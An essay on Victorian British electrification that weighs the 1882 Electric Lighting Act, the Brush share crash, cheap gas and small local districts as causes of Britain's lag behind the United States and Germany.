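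The household comparison doesn't include Britain, but customer numbers give some idea of how many homes had electricity. Bloomfield puts the number of customers, including shops and other businesses, at about 1 million in 1920 (one for every 43 people) and 11.9 million in 1947 (one for every four). The great majority of British homes must still have been without electricity in 1920, almost forty years after the first Electric Lighting Act.

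### When the gap closed, and what kind of gap it was

Whether and when Britain caught up depends on the comparison. It may have matched Germany in public supply per person by the First World War, and on Li's figures its consumption was nearly four-fifths of Germany's in 1931. It did not catch up with the United States in this period. British consumption in 1947, at 747 kWh per person, was still below American output in 1930. This suggests a lag of about seventeen years, though the two figures may not cover quite the same things. Ristuccia and Solomou found a similar lag of fifteen years for factories. Kennedy and Delargy say the gap that existed in 1890 kept widening, which fits the American comparison better than the German one.

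British manufacturers also paid more for electricity than American ones. Ristuccia and Solomou calculate that the British paid 0.80d. per kWh in 1935, about 1.65 American cents. American manufacturers paid 1.27 cents in 1929 and 1.02 in 1937, so the British price was about 50 per cent higher. They attribute most of the difference to cheap American coal and oil. If they are right, American factories would have used more electricity than British ones even under identical laws, and regulation would not explain part of the gap in factory power.

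In Germany the average steam-driven generating unit grew from 360 kilowatts in 1895 to 1,780 in 1913. Britain still had 666 separate electricity undertakings in 1931, five years after Parliament voted for a national grid. Small undertakings could connect a town quickly and still charge a high price for electricity. Towns of similar size began public supply at very different times under the same national law. Leamington Spa started in 1887 and Ayr in 1896, but Llanelli did not start until 1911 and Workington until 1925, according to Bloomfield.

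Some writers who complain about Britain's electrical lag mean its manufacturers. Germany led in output per person. The *Monograph of the electrical industry*, a survey from the 1920s, puts the output of electrical goods in 1913 at about 1,300 million marks in Germany and 1,400 million in the United States, which is about 19 marks per person in Germany and 14 in the United States. Shiman describes how British makers could not keep foreign producers out of their home market in the late 1890s.

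A country could electrify without a strong electrical equipment industry, or have a strong industry but connect few homes. In 1888 Kyoto sent a young engineer, Tanabe Sakuro, to Colorado to learn about hydroelectric power, and used what he learned to build a station. British towns could also buy equipment from abroad, and by the late 1890s many did. A law that discouraged supply companies in the 1880s could have hurt British manufacturers by taking away their customers at home, and that damage could have lasted long after the towns had electric light.

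## Did the 1882 Act cause the collapse of British supply in the 1880s?

The Act had little to do with the crash in electrical shares, which began in June 1882 while Parliament was still amending the bill. The Act probably held back the building of central stations between 1883 and 1887. The crash also slowed construction, and the evidence supports only a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

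### The case against the Act

R. E. B. Crompton, an engineer who made dynamos and lit part of Kensington, blamed the Act in his 1928 memoirs. A. A. Bright, a historian of the electric lamp industry, wrote in 1949 that the Act had "stifled commercial development". Ranald Michie agreed in 1988 and quoted the financier R. H. Benson, who thought the government had driven "too hard a bargain" on behalf of the towns. Thomas Hughes, a historian of early power systems, also blamed the Act in 1962 and 1983, though with more qualifications. Kennedy and Delargy, who dispute this view, list most of these writers in their 2020 article and object that none of them considered the evidence in detail.

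The critics can point first to the provisional orders. Hansard records 106 applications in the first round in 1882 and only 14 more by July 1884. From then until February 1888, the number of orders granted rose only from 73 to 74, and the Board of Trade knew of none in use. The few companies that sold electricity to the public must have done so without an order.

The critics also cite investment figures. New supply companies raised about £126,000 from 1883 to 1886, and then £995,000 in 1887 and 1888, when Parliament was about to double the time before a council could buy them out.

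Tramways already worked under the same purchase clause, and such clauses were common by 1882, but Gordon gave reasons why this one would still frighten investors in electricity. A tram company had its street to itself and could expect passengers from the first day, because people did not need educating to try a penny ride. An electricity company had to compete with gas, and its customers had to pay for wiring and get over their fear of shocks and fires. It might need most of its 21 years just to build up the business.

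The unused orders are weaker evidence against the Act than they seem. Companies sent in most of the applications in the autumn of 1882, when the 21-year clause was already law, so the clause did not deter them from applying, though applying was cheap compared with building a station. Parliament was still debating the first orders in August 1883. By then many electrical companies were in serious trouble, and a company with no money would have left its order unused under any law. Of the 20 supply companies that had sold shares on the London Stock Exchange by the end of 1882, 12 were in liquidation before the end of 1885.

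### The Brush boom and crash

Most of those failed companies belonged to one group. Anglo-American Brush, a London company formed in December 1880, had bought the rights outside North America to the arc-lighting system of the Ohio inventor Charles Brush. It sold equipment and regional rights to use the system. The buyers of these rights, known as concessionaires, then raised money from the public to put the system into use. There were sixteen concessionaires, twelve in Britain and four for overseas markets.

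British electric lighting was not short of money in 1882. British electrical companies raised about £2.2 million that year, and the Brush group accounted for roughly half of it. Kennedy and Delargy (2025) compare the £1.2 million that the group raised before 1883 with the £370,000 that Edison had raised by 1886.

The industry was short of working equipment. Brush's dynamos powered too few arc lamps to give light as cheaply as buyers had expected. Anglo-American Brush had also bought the rights to an incandescent lamp by the English inventor St George Lane-Fox, but until 1884 it had no generator that could run the lamps. The concessionaires had spent so much on rights that they had little left to fix these problems. The London concessionaire, Metropolitan Brush, raised £297,000 and paid £235,000 of it for its concession. It went into voluntary liquidation in 1884, and its shareholders got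 nothing.

Share prices did not reflect these problems at first. On 16 May 1882 the stock market valued Anglo-American Brush's £238,000 of paid-up capital at £1.72 million, but three days later that value had fallen by £600,000. *The Economist* warned that week that nine electrical prospectuses made flatly contradictory claims, and it did not mention regulation among its concerns. The company promoter H. Osborne O'Hagan remembered short sellers, who profit when a share falls, spreading rumours against the company, such as "See what has happened in Paris", although nobody knew what had happened there. Between April and June Brush's shares had risen by about 220 per cent, and those of Robert Hammond, the group's best salesman, by 480 per cent. By the end of December both had lost 80 per cent of their peak value.

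The directors of Anglo-American Brush then made things worse by paying shareholders a special dividend of 100 per cent in August. According to Kennedy and Delargy's 2011 paper, the year's dividends came to about £268,000, more than half of what the company had received from its concessionaires. The chairman, Sir Henry Tyler, admitted at the meeting that the group had sold more sub-concessions and installed fewer lights than the directors would have liked.

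In December the company demanded more money from its shareholders to repay bank loans it had not told them about. It could do this because most outside investors held partly paid shares, which meant the company could demand the rest of the price later. The directors and their allies held fully paid shares, so they owed nothing. By early 1884 a share on which investors had paid £8 was selling for £1.

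The special dividend can't have started the crash, because the shares had been falling since June. It better explains why the slump lasted. It left the concessionaires without the technical help they had expected, and as they failed they sold off their equipment cheaply, which made it harder for others to sell theirs. When the Maxim-Weston Electric Company tried to raise £24,300 in 1883, it had to sell the shares at a 75 per cent discount and got £6,075. Hammond could not raise any money and wound up his company in 1885.

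The 1882 Act did not apply to the overseas concessionaires' markets, but all four did badly, and together they returned less than a tenth of the cash that shareholders had put in. The British concessionaires, excluding two small companies on the south coast, also returned less than a tenth. So the Brush companies would probably have failed under any law. This comparison doesn't show what would have happened to a sounder company, since all sixteen had bought into the same technology.

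A sounder company would still have struggled before about 1885. Edison's New York station lost money until that year, and his Manchester company made its first clear profit only in 1887. So in 1883 and 1884 British investors had no profitable Edison station to copy, though the Americans built stations without one.

Some of the people who blamed the Act also needed an excuse. The Electric "Sun" Lamp company raised £20,200 in 1882 with a board of prominent men. One of them, Lord Brabourne, admitted that he could not discuss the difference between series and parallel wiring. The company went into liquidation early in 1884, and the directors blamed the Board of Trade.

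### Did the bill move share prices?

Kennedy and Delargy went further and tested whether investors reacted to the bill at all. They used an event study, a standard method for finding out whether share prices moved unusually when news arrived. The method starts with an estimate of how a share normally moves with the market:

*R* = *α* + *βM*

Here *R* is the share's return in a given week, *M* is the return on a market index, and *α* and *β* are constants the researcher estimates from the data. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return the formula predicts. If investors feared the purchase clause, abnormal returns should have been negative when the clause first appeared and positive each time Parliament softened it.

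The 2011 paper tracks three companies (Anglo-American Brush, Hammond and Swan) using weekly prices from *The Economist* and an index of three railways, three banks and three gas companies.

| Date in 1882 | News | Expected if investors feared the clause | Abnormal returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | Draft bill, with purchase after 7 years | Negative | Sharply positive over the following weeks |
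| End of May | Term raised to 15 years | Positive | Negative the next week, before a record high in early June |
| 18 August | Bill becomes law, with 21 years | Positive | Sharply negative, as they had been since the end of June |

The shares moved every time in the opposite direction from what we would expect if the Act had caused the collapse. Kennedy and Delargy concluded in 2020 that regulation had an "imperceptible impact" on the industry's stock market launch.

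The test is very weak, however, and the 2011 paper calls the evidence "fragile". The estimate of *β* was close to zero and statistically insignificant, so the index explained almost none of these shares' normal movement. Each abnormal return was therefore little more than the week's price change minus an average. The shares probably had no normal pattern yet, because Hammond's company was only about two months old when the draft bill came out and Swan's did not yet exist.

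The dates are also a problem. The Commons had publicly agreed to the 21-year maximum on 14 August, so the terms were no longer news when the bill became law four days later. Shareholders in Anglo-American Brush had also just voted themselves the special dividend, which makes it hard to infer anything else from the August prices.

Even if investors were perfectly rational, the effect on share prices might have been hard to see. In the worked example earlier, they would have valued the station at about £137,000 if the council could buy it after 15 years and at £156,000 if the council had to wait 21. The last extension, from 15 years to 21, was therefore worth about 14 per cent to a supply company, and a change of that size might not stand out in shares that could lose a third of their value in three days on a rumour.

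The three companies also mainly sold equipment and patent rights, and the clause bound only suppliers. That objection is weaker for Anglo-American Brush than for Swan, because Brush earned much of its money by selling territories to supply companies and owned shares in them. Anything that made supply less profitable should have hurt Brush too.

Most importantly, the April bill would also let companies dig up the streets, which they badly needed to do. An investor could reasonably have welcomed the bill as a whole while wanting better terms in its purchase clause. So even if the bill had caused the rise in April, the rise would not show that investors ignored the clause.

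The study is good enough to reject the idea that the bill burst the bubble, because prices rose under the harshest terms and collapsed as the terms improved. It does not show whether the prospect of losing a station in 1905 put people off building one in 1884.

### Stations that avoided the Act

A few people sold electricity in the 1880s without applying for an order. Robert Hammond's demonstrations in Hastings, Eastbourne and Brighton led local people to start public supply there in 1882. Others ran lines over the rooftops or supplied their neighbours. Sir Coutts Lindsay built a station at his Grosvenor Gallery in New Bond Street, London, and residents of some blocks of flats shared the cost of a generator. Several London supply companies later grew out of these schemes.

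The 2025 article therefore argues that enterprising people could sidestep the law. Its examples are real but weaker than they sound, because the Eastbourne and Hastings companies date from February and March 1882, before the Act. They were also tiny. Eastbourne raised £10,250 in 1882 and Hastings £5,000, while Metropolitan Brush raised nearly £300,000.

Brighton's town council obtained an order in 1883 but did not use it. A private company went on supplying electricity without permission, and the council refused to hand over its order. When the Board of Trade threatened to revoke the order, the council set up its own supply, and the two competed for more than three years until the company sold out to the council in 1894. The Board's list of unused orders therefore included a town that had electric light. Local authorities held 15 of the 74 orders, and Brighton shows that a council could hold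 one without using it.

The most successful unauthorised supplier was in Liverpool. Two engineers, Arthur Holmes and John Vaudrey, founded a company there in January 1883 and ran its cables over the roofs to hotels, theatres and shops. It paid dividends of £600 in both 1885 and 1886, or 6 per cent a year on its £10,000 of capital, a respectable return for any British company at the time. This is good evidence that a small central station could make money in a British city before the reform.

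The company's later accounts support the argument less well. The original £10,000 was the founders' own valuation of what they had put in. They raised no cash by selling shares until 1887, when they doubled the capital. The company got a licence to lay cables under the streets in 1888 and a fuller permission in 1889.

| Liverpool company | Capital raised |
|---|---|
| 1883–86 | £10,000 (founders' valuation, no cash) |
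| 1887 | £10,000 |
| 1888–94 | £249,000 |

More than nine-tenths of the capital arrived in or after the year when the company got legal access to the streets. That access may not have been the only reason, because demand was also growing and generators were improving. But a business that depends on the goodwill of roof owners has limited room to grow, and few investors would put a quarter of a million pounds into one.

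Kennedy and Delargy ask why there weren't more people like Holmes and Vaudrey, and suspect "entrepreneurial timidity". The Liverpool accounts suggest another possible reason, that avoiding the Act meant staying small and so losing most of the advantage of a central station.

### What the councils paid

The companies that councils bought were good investments on average, which is evidence against the claim that the purchase clause threatened to ruin investors. Kennedy and Delargy found 17 companies that councils bought before 1914 and calculated the internal rate of return on each. This is the yearly interest rate that would have turned the shareholders' payments into the dividends and sale money they eventually received. The average in the 2025 article, weighted by the amount invested, is 11.1 per cent, nearly double the 6 per cent or so that investors in British companies typically earned.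 Sheffield's company made 19.6 per cent and Birmingham's 17.1.

The average return depends on the method. It was 9.0 per cent in the 2011 paper and 12.84 per cent in the 2020 article, which weighted companies by the price the council paid and so gave more weight to those that sold well. The text of the 2025 article gives 11.1 per cent as the average for 14 companies, leaving out three that councils bought from liquidators, but the accompanying table averages all 17 and enters those three at zero. Their shareholders got nothing back, a return of minus 100 per cent, and entering that figure would lower the average to about 5.8 per cent. That is too low, because it treats one total loss as if it happened every year. Leaving the three out gives about 11.7 per cent. The failed companies had only 5 per cent of the money, so it is fair to say that the typical pound invested in these companies did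 well.

This is much less clear evidence about the 1882 Act. All the purchases happened in 1894 or later, after the 1888 reform had given companies 42 years before compulsory purchase, and only four of the companies definitely existed before 1888.

| Company | Founded | Bought | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbourne | 1882 | 1899 | 12.4% |
| Hastings | 1882 | 1898 | 4.3% |
| Liverpool | 1883 | 1896 | 9.3% |
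| Brighton | 1885 | 1894 | 2.7% |

The Board knew of no provisional order in use before the reform, so none of these four was working under one. There is therefore no case of a company that both built and sold a station on the 1882 terms. The first 21-year periods would have ended in 1904, long after Parliament had changed the law.

The sales were also nearly all voluntary. A council that wanted the business in 1898 could not wait a year or two and take it for the price of the plant, so it had to make an attractive offer. Eastbourne's shareholders had put in about £21,000, and they received £6,000 in dividends over 17 years and £38,000 from the council. Most of their profit came from the sale, and the 1882 clause would have let the council pay only for the plant. Winchester's council was the only one to buy compulsorily, in 1911, and investors there earned a return of 5.6 per cent.

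Kennedy and Delargy conclude that the fears of the early 1880s were "badly misguided". That may be so, but investors in 1883 could not know what councils would pay in the late 1890s, and a mistaken fear can deter investment as much as a correct one. The average also leaves out any companies that people decided not to found because of the clause.

### The money that came back in 1887

The best evidence on the Act comes from comparing supply companies with equipment makers. The purchase clause applied to suppliers, while the crash frightened investors away from anything electrical. If the crash alone caused the collapse, both kinds of company should have lost and regained their funding at the same time. The next table uses figures from the 2025 article, in thousands of pounds, and counts only companies launched after 1882.

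| Year | New supply companies | New equipment makers |
|---|---|---|
| 1883 | 50 | 34 |
| 1884 | 1 | 45 |
| 1885 | 15 | 35 |
| 1886 | 60 | 6 |
| 1887 | 561 | 28 |
| 1888 | 434 | 311 |

In 1882 supply companies raised £1,190,000 and equipment makers £967,000. From 1883 to 1886 new companies of each kind raised only about £30,000 a year, roughly 3 per cent of the 1882 level. These similar falls point towards the crash as the main cause, because a fall caused mainly by the purchase clause should have reduced investment in supply more than in equipment.

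In 1887 new supply companies raised more than nine times as much as the year before, while new equipment makers raised hardly anything until 1888. Something had changed for suppliers in particular, and the natural explanation is the prospect of a better law.

This comparison is not conclusive. Equipment makers sold to supply companies, so a law that hurt supply would have hurt them too, which could explain why both fell equally. Investors had also not given up on electricity entirely, since the merged Edison and Swan company, a well-regarded equipment maker, easily raised £44,600 in 1884. The totals are also small enough that a single large company could change the result.

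Kennedy and Delargy have drawn opposite conclusions from the timing of the 1887 investment. Their 2011 paper notes that ten supply companies had registered with the Stock Exchange and were operating or preparing to operate before the amending Act passed in June 1888. They argue that if the old law had been such a deterrent, investors would have waited until Parliament changed it. A reform had already failed in 1886 for lack of parliamentary time, and nobody in 1887 could be sure that the next one would pass.

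In 2025 they took the same wave of share issues as proof that the 1882 Act had been restrictive, because the wave began when investors expected the Act to be revised. They also cite Tom McGovern and Tom McLean's study of the Newcastle supply company as evidence that many of the companies that issued shares after the amendment had been waiting for it.

The later reading is more convincing. If a lot of money had been waiting for reform, the amount raised should have jumped again once the law was certain, but it barely moved. According to the 2011 paper, electrical companies raised a total of £462,000 from ordinary shares in 1887, £457,000 in 1888 and £455,000 in 1889. Companies that expected reform did have a good reason to raise money early and be first in the best districts, and investors may have been confident of reform by 1887. But other things may have brought some of the money back,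 such as better generators and the example of stations that now made a profit.

### How much of the delay, and which part of the Act?

Kennedy and Delargy have changed their position. In 2011 they wrote that the legislation was "either irrelevant or of only trivial importance" compared with the industry's immediate problems. In 2025 they wrote that the Act "undeniably inhibited British electrification", though they warned against exaggerating the effect. They still rank the Brush crash as the main cause, and add the early death of Sir William Siemens in November 1883. Siemens had built a water-powered public station at Godalming in Surrey and was running one of the strongest electrical firms in Britain. After his death, his elder brother Werner, in Berlin, kept the London firm to its profitable telegraph cables and left lighting and traction to the family's German business.

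The Act can be blamed for a delay of at most about four years, from the summer of 1883, the earliest that companies could have used their orders, to 1887, when investors were funding supply companies again. The delay it caused was probably about two years or less, because equipment makers could hardly raise money in those years either, and supply companies would have faced the same investors even under an ideal law. These estimates cover only the delay in starting. If weak demand at home in those years also stunted British equipment makers, as Kennedy and Delargy believe, the damage lasted longer.

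It is harder to say which part of the Act did the harm. The traditional answer is the 21-year purchase clause. The 1888 reform gives this some support, since its main benefit to the companies was a longer term. But the 2020 article notes that when the question came up in Germany in 1909, people there considered 21 years of secure tenure appropriate. By then electricity was an established business with customers waiting, so a term that was long enough in 1909 may have been too short in 1883.

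In 2025 Kennedy and Delargy moved the blame from the clause to the role the Act gave local authorities, which could obstruct a company without having to supply electricity themselves. Brighton fits that description. But in 2011 they had written that municipal obstruction "was not a problem in the 1880s", and some contemporary evidence supports that view. According to Hansard, one MP complained in August 1883 that the Board of Trade was "bent upon coercing the local authorities" into accepting companies they didn't want. By then the Board had approved dozens of company orders, and it could continue to do so without the councils' consent.

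Council obstruction therefore doesn't explain why the holders of 59 company orders failed to build, since they already had permission. They lacked money, which the crash had already made very hard to raise. The purchase clause is the part of the Act most likely to have made it harder.

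## Could cheap gas explain the gap without the law?

Cheap gas explains part of Britain's lag behind the United States, mainly in street lighting and lower-income homes. It explains much less of the lull in station building between 1883 and 1887, because gas was cheap before, during and after those years.

### The price of gas

The economist Ian Byatt did most to make gas the leading explanation. In *The British electrical industry, 1875-1914* (1962), he studied the industry partly because some people blamed its slow growth for that of the whole economy. In a 1979 book, he argued that electricity supply could not develop in Britain while gas was so much cheaper there than in America. Many historians agreed, and Shiman set out to test the argument.

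In 1883 the average British price of gas was about 64 cents per thousand cubic feet, at five dollars to the pound. London's largest company charged 79 cents, and New York's companies charged $2.25. An ordinary burner used about five cubic feet an hour, so an hour of light from one burner cost 0.4 cents in London and 1.1 cents in New York.

Shiman divided the $1.46 difference between New York and London into three parts.

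| Source of the difference | Cents per thousand cubic feet |
|---|---|
| Dearer coal and labour in New York | 21 |
| Higher profits in New York | 70 |
| Inefficiency and bribes | 55 |

The first figure comes from a contemporary estimate that allows 9 cents for wages and 12 cents for coal, after accounting for by-product sales. English gasworks recovered two-thirds of the price of their coal by selling coke, tar and ammonia, while American ones recovered half or less. The profit figure comes from a New York Senate inquiry, which found that the city's seven main companies made 99 cents on each thousand cubic feet in 1883, compared with about 27 cents in Britain.

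The 55 cents is the remainder, so it is the least certain of the three figures. But it is close to another estimate, which found that an efficient company should have been able to make and deliver gas in New York for 65 cents, 53 cents less than the 118 that the real companies spent. On these figures, only about a seventh of the price difference came from costs that the gas companies could not avoid.

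New York's gas companies could therefore have cut their prices by almost a dollar to keep electricity out, but they did not. They had fixed the $2.25 price by secret agreement in 1879. It fell to $1.75 in 1884, after a new gas company entered the market, and to $1.50 in 1885, when the state legislature ordered a reduction. Shiman suggests that the early central stations were too small to justify a citywide price cut.

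British law may have helped to keep gas cheap. Shiman argues that Britain's limits on gas dividends held prices down. Matthews (1981), in *The London Gasworks*, doubts this and argues that prices and profits would have been much the same under free competition. If Shiman is right, Parliament had made electricity's main rival cheaper well before it passed any law on electricity.

### One arc lamp against five gas lamps

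A Brush arc lamp gave roughly a hundred times as much light as a gas street lamp, but it replaced only about five of them, because spacing the lamps much farther apart would have left long dark stretches. By the mid-1880s many large American cities were paying $200 a year for each arc lamp, or 5 cents an hour if it burned for 4,000 hours.

British companies should have been able to charge less, since cheap coal and labour lowered the cost of electricity as well as gas. An arc lamp used about 3.5 pounds of coal an hour. Shiman puts London coal at about a dollar a ton less than New York coal, which saved 0.16 cents an hour. Lower wages saved another half a cent or more, giving a British price of about 4.3 cents an hour, or 2d.

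| | Gas price per thousand cubic feet | Five gas lamps, per hour | One arc lamp, per hour | Extra cost of the arc lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American city with $2 gas | $2.00 | 5.0 cents | 5.0 cents | none |
| New York, 1885 | $1.50 | 3.75 cents | 5.0 cents | 33% |
| London, 1883 | $0.79 | 2.0 cents | 4.3 cents | about 120% |

Cheaper coal and labour explain only 21 cents of the difference between London's gas price and New York's 1885 price. If that had been the whole difference, London gas would have cost $1.29 and five gas lamps would have cost 3.2 cents an hour. An arc lamp would have cost 33 per cent more than the five gas lamps, the same premium as in New York. So cheap coal and labour barely changed how the price of electric light compared with that of gas. Arc lamps looked so expensive in London because its gas companies took smaller profits and ran their works better.

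Some offers of electric lighting were more expensive than gas. Chelsea's vestry, the elected parish council, received a bid at double its gas bill. The Brush company in Scotland asked 3d. an hour. In one London district Brush charged about 1.1d., slightly more than the cost of the gas, and still reportedly lost money.

The cost comparison between arc and gas lighting depends heavily on how many gas lamps each arc lamp replaced. In London, the two would have cost the same if each arc lamp had replaced eleven gas lamps. When New York started using arc lamps in 1881, each one replaced 23. A British council that accepted widely spaced lamps might have paid no more for arc lighting than for gas.

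### Who would pay for brighter streets

In 1881 New York's arc lamps cost 17 per cent less than the gas lamps they replaced. By 1885 the price of an arc lamp had fallen by a quarter, but the city had put the lamps so much closer together that it was paying more than three times the cost of gas, a larger premium than the one London refused.

Other American cities paid smaller premiums for electric light. Shiman finds that most cities paid 5 to 40 per cent more for it than for gas. In 1884 Detroit accepted a Brush bid 35 per cent above the gas company's and hung the lamps from 72 towers, most of them 104 feet high. Boston was one of the few cities to return to gas, in 1884, and saved 21 per cent.

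British cities ran extensive trials of arc lighting in 1882, and many returned to gas immediately afterwards. They also rejected brighter gas lamps. Burner makers responded to the arc lamp by making gas lamps of 80 to 500 candlepower, and London tried some in place of the electric lamps it had rejected, but gave them up because they cost three or four times as much as ordinary gas lighting. This is the best evidence that the Electric Lighting Act was not what kept British streets dim, since the Act did not affect councils' choice of gas lamps.

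Shiman thinks British officials were careful, perhaps obsessive, about cost. The vestry of Newington, in south London, called cost "the main question" in electric lighting. Another London authority said it was inviting electric bids to force down the price of gas. American councils knew less about costs and were more open to corruption, and shopkeepers pressed them for bright streets. So the American premium was due partly to demand for brighter light and partly to poor accounting or corruption.

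American investors were also too optimistic. Many central stations in smaller cities went bankrupt and had to reorganise. Some of the American lead in stations therefore came from investments that cautious investors would have avoided, though the towns still got electric light.

### Indoor lighting

Street lighting is a narrow test of Byatt's argument, because about nine-tenths of the lighting market was indoors. Indoors, an incandescent lamp was no brighter than a gas burner, so it had to compete on cleanliness and convenience.

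By a rough calculation, indoor electric light in London could cost more than twice as much as gas. Matthews gives the efficiency of an 1884 bulb as 3.5 lumens per watt, so a 16-candlepower lamp needed nearly 60 watts. At Edison's maximum London price of 9d. per unit (one kilowatt-hour), it would have cost about a halfpenny an hour. A gas burner of the same brightness cost less than a fifth of a penny an hour in London, but would have cost about a halfpenny at New York gas prices. A London household that watched its lighting bill therefore had a strong reason to stay with gas, much stronger than a New York household had.

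Matthews nevertheless concludes that cheap gas slowed electric lighting "by very little". In 1902, the light of 1,000 candles for an hour cost 12.5d. from electric bulbs, 11.2d. from a good older gas burner and 2.1d. from the newest kind. The people who had chosen electricity by then, although it was more expensive, were mostly well off, and Matthews thinks the price of gas hardly mattered to them. This shows that cheap gas did not put off the rich, but it is weaker evidence about slightly less wealthy people, who might have switched if gas had cost what it did in New York. Matthews thinks there were few such people but admits that the number is guesswork.

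Rich customers mattered most to the first central stations. Kennedy and Delargy describe how the merged Edison and Swan company sold its lamps briskly in the 1880s to wealthy homes, hotels, restaurants and theatres, above all in London. These buyers had gas available but paid for something better, and a central station could have served many of them.

Kennedy and Delargy (2011) add that Edison sought out towns with gas. They say he found towns without it unattractive as markets and demanded full payment in cash there. Where a local company had to compete with gas, he accepted some of its shares as payment for equipment. They take this as a sign of confidence. It also suggests that Edison saw gas as a risk that local investors would not take on alone.

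### Better burners, mantles and coin meters

The gas industry's most effective improvements came after the gap had opened. The regenerative burner, which Friedrich Siemens of Dresden invented in 1879, used heat from the flame to warm the incoming air. It doubled the light from each cubic foot of gas, but it was practical only for large lamps.

The gas mantle mattered far more. Carl Auer von Welsbach, an Austrian chemist, patented it in 1885. He soaked a cotton mesh in compounds of thorium and cerium and burned away the cotton, which left a gauze that glowed brightly in a hot flame. Early mantles gave about 10 candles per cubic foot of gas, four times as much light as the flat flames in most homes. Welsbach set up a British company in 1887, but at first the slightest draught destroyed the mantles. The company had sold only 20,000 by 1893, but 600,000 by 1896.

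The coin meter let people buy gas a pennyworth at a time, so companies could supply households they would not have given credit. Liverpool's gas company introduced it in 1892. By 1906 Britain had two million coin meters, serving 38 per cent of private gas customers. Companies also hired out cookers. South London's main gas company had 10,000 on hire in 1889 and 120,000 in 1900.

Working-class homes mostly took up gas in place of oil, candles or darkness, so these inventions took few customers from electricity directly, but they made it harder for electricity to reach those homes later. Matthews estimates that in 1907 electricity accounted for about 20 per cent of spending on gas and electric lighting and supplied 6 or 7 per cent of the light. None of this can explain the gap in the 1880s. In those years, as Kennedy and Delargy argue in their 2025 article, the gas industry's reprieve came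 from the Brush crash and not from its own efforts.

### Councils that owned gasworks

Local authorities sold a third of Britain's gas in 1885, and many of them used the profits to keep local taxes down. Manchester's gasworks paid for a town hall and then contributed £30,000 a year to other improvements. Birmingham's contributed about £25,000 a year. In 1883, the eight municipal gasworks that Matthews studied made 14.6d. on each thousand cubic feet and the ten companies made 10.8d., though they charged almost the same price. A council with a gasworks stood to lose money if its residents switched to electric light.

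This motive connects the gas explanation to the legal one, as when Barrow's council used the 1888 Act to protect its gasworks. But it does little to explain the delay before 1888, when a company could get an order without the council's consent. London's councils owned no gasworks and still turned down arc lamps. Some councils that owned gasworks also adopted electricity themselves, as Manchester did when its Gas Committee started the city's first electricity supply.

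### How much of the gap was gas?

Gas prices do not explain the timing. The average American price fell from $3.15 in 1878 to $1.42 in 1890, so gas was getting cheaper while American electric companies were pulling ahead of British ones. Gas was also getting cheaper in Britain when money returned to supply companies in 1887. Cheap gas could have kept the British industry small, but it does not easily explain why the industry stopped in 1883 and started again four years later.

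Kennedy and Delargy's 2020 article goes further and finds that gas competition had no perceptible effect on the electrical industry's stock market launch. That finding is about investors in 1882, and customers may have taken more notice of gas.

Shiman gives no figure for gas's share of the gap. He calls the price difference "certainly important" but also cites the British concern with cost, the Act and the hostility of local authorities. The evidence suggests that the effect of cheap gas varied by market. Together with the councils' refusal to pay for brightness, it probably explains most of the gap in street lighting. It could also explain many of the missing stations in smaller towns, where electric light was a luxury few residents could afford. It explains little of the shortage in the rich districts of London, where people clearly wanted electric light.

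Cheap gas also made the purchase clause more damaging. The clause cost investors most where profits came slowly, and cheap gas was one of the main reasons to expect slow profits. The same 21-year term would therefore have put off more investors in Britain than in a country with expensive gas.

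## Did local control hold back British power stations and trams?

Small districts probably did more lasting harm to British electricity supply than the purchase clause, though the clause was one reason the districts stayed small. A similar clause harmed tramways more directly, because many companies' 21-year terms ran out just as electric trams became practical.

In their 2025 article, Kennedy and Delargy also blame local authorities for what happened after 1888. Even Liverpool, with its flourishing supply company, ended up with a system confined to the city and too small to generate as cheaply as a regional one. Kennedy and Delargy credit Byatt and Leslie Hannah, a historian of the industry before nationalisation, with looking beyond the 21-year term. Hughes also treats "political parochialism" as a major obstacle to large power systems in *Managing Change*.

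The districts were not obviously too small when Parliament chose them, though the technology outgrew them within a decade. According to Bloomfield, an early direct-current system rarely reached customers more than a mile and a half from its station, so it could serve at most seven square miles. Camberwell, the largest of London's parish vestries, covered about the same area.

### Why large systems became cheaper

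Alternating current largely removed the limit on distance, because transformers let it travel at high voltage. At 10,000 volts, a wire carries the same power with about a ninetieth of the current it would need at 110 volts, and loses about one eight-thousandth as much energy to heat. So a station could stand outside the crowded centre, on a riverside site with cheap land, coal deliveries by water and plenty of cooling water.

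The steam turbine gave large power stations an advantage over small ones. In a turbine, steam spins a bladed shaft instead of pushing pistons back and forth. Engineers could build turbines much larger than piston engines, and large turbines generated more electricity from each ton of coal.

A large area also brought together customers who used electricity at different times. Suppose a residential district uses 150 kilowatts on average and peaks at 1,000 in the evening. A factory district uses 300 on average and peaks at 1,000 during working hours. Two separate stations need 2,000 kilowatts of plant. If the combined demand never exceeds 1,400, one system can serve both districts with 30 per cent less plant. Its load factor is 32 per cent, against 15 and 30 per cent for the separate stations.

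Connected stations could also share their spare plant. If four separate stations each run one engine and keep another in reserve, they have eight engines in total. If the four are connected, five or six may be enough.

### Ferranti's station at Deptford

The engineer Sebastian de Ferranti tried to exploit these savings in London in the late 1880s. He joined the Grosvenor Gallery's electricity business in 1886, and the next year its owners moved it into a new company, the London Electric Supply Corporation, with a nominal capital of £1 million. *The London Electricity Board Area* (Bloomfield, 2023) describes the plan to build a station at Deptford, on the Thames, that would eventually generate 150,000 horsepower, and to run a 10,000-volt cable along a railway to Charing Cross.

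The corporation applied to supply the City of London and 27 other local districts. Rivals wanted many of the same streets, and there were six applications for Kensington alone. The Board of Trade therefore sent Major Francis Marindin, one of its railway inspectors, to hold a public inquiry in April 1889. It lasted 18 days, and eight companies and 13 local authorities took part. Objectors warned that one accident at Deptford could cut off everyone's supply, and called the 10,000-volt main a "gigantic experiment".

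Marindin recommended at most two companies in any district, using different systems. The Spectator's *The Lighting of London*, an article from that May, explains that nobody wanted an unlimited number of companies digging up the streets, but that competition between two might restrain both. Most applicants used alternating current, which at the time could not drive motors. Where every applicant used it, Marindin would admit only one and reserve the second place for a system that could drive motors. The rule made sense in 1889, but engineers developed good alternating-current motors within a few years.

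The purchase clause also favoured small districts. The Spectator noted that a council taking over after 42 years should not have to buy the plant of four or five rivals. The new London County Council told Marindin that no single vestry could buy a large undertaking that served many parishes. It asked for the power to buy such companies itself but did not get it until 1908. Until then, no local authority could buy the whole of a company that supplied customers all over London from one big station, so such a company did not fit the law.

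Ferranti's company received exclusive rights only south of the river. In the centre, it could sell alternating current in competition with new direct-current companies. In August that year, according to Hansard, the Earl of Crawford told the Lords that the Board had practically based its London bills on the evidence from this inquiry.

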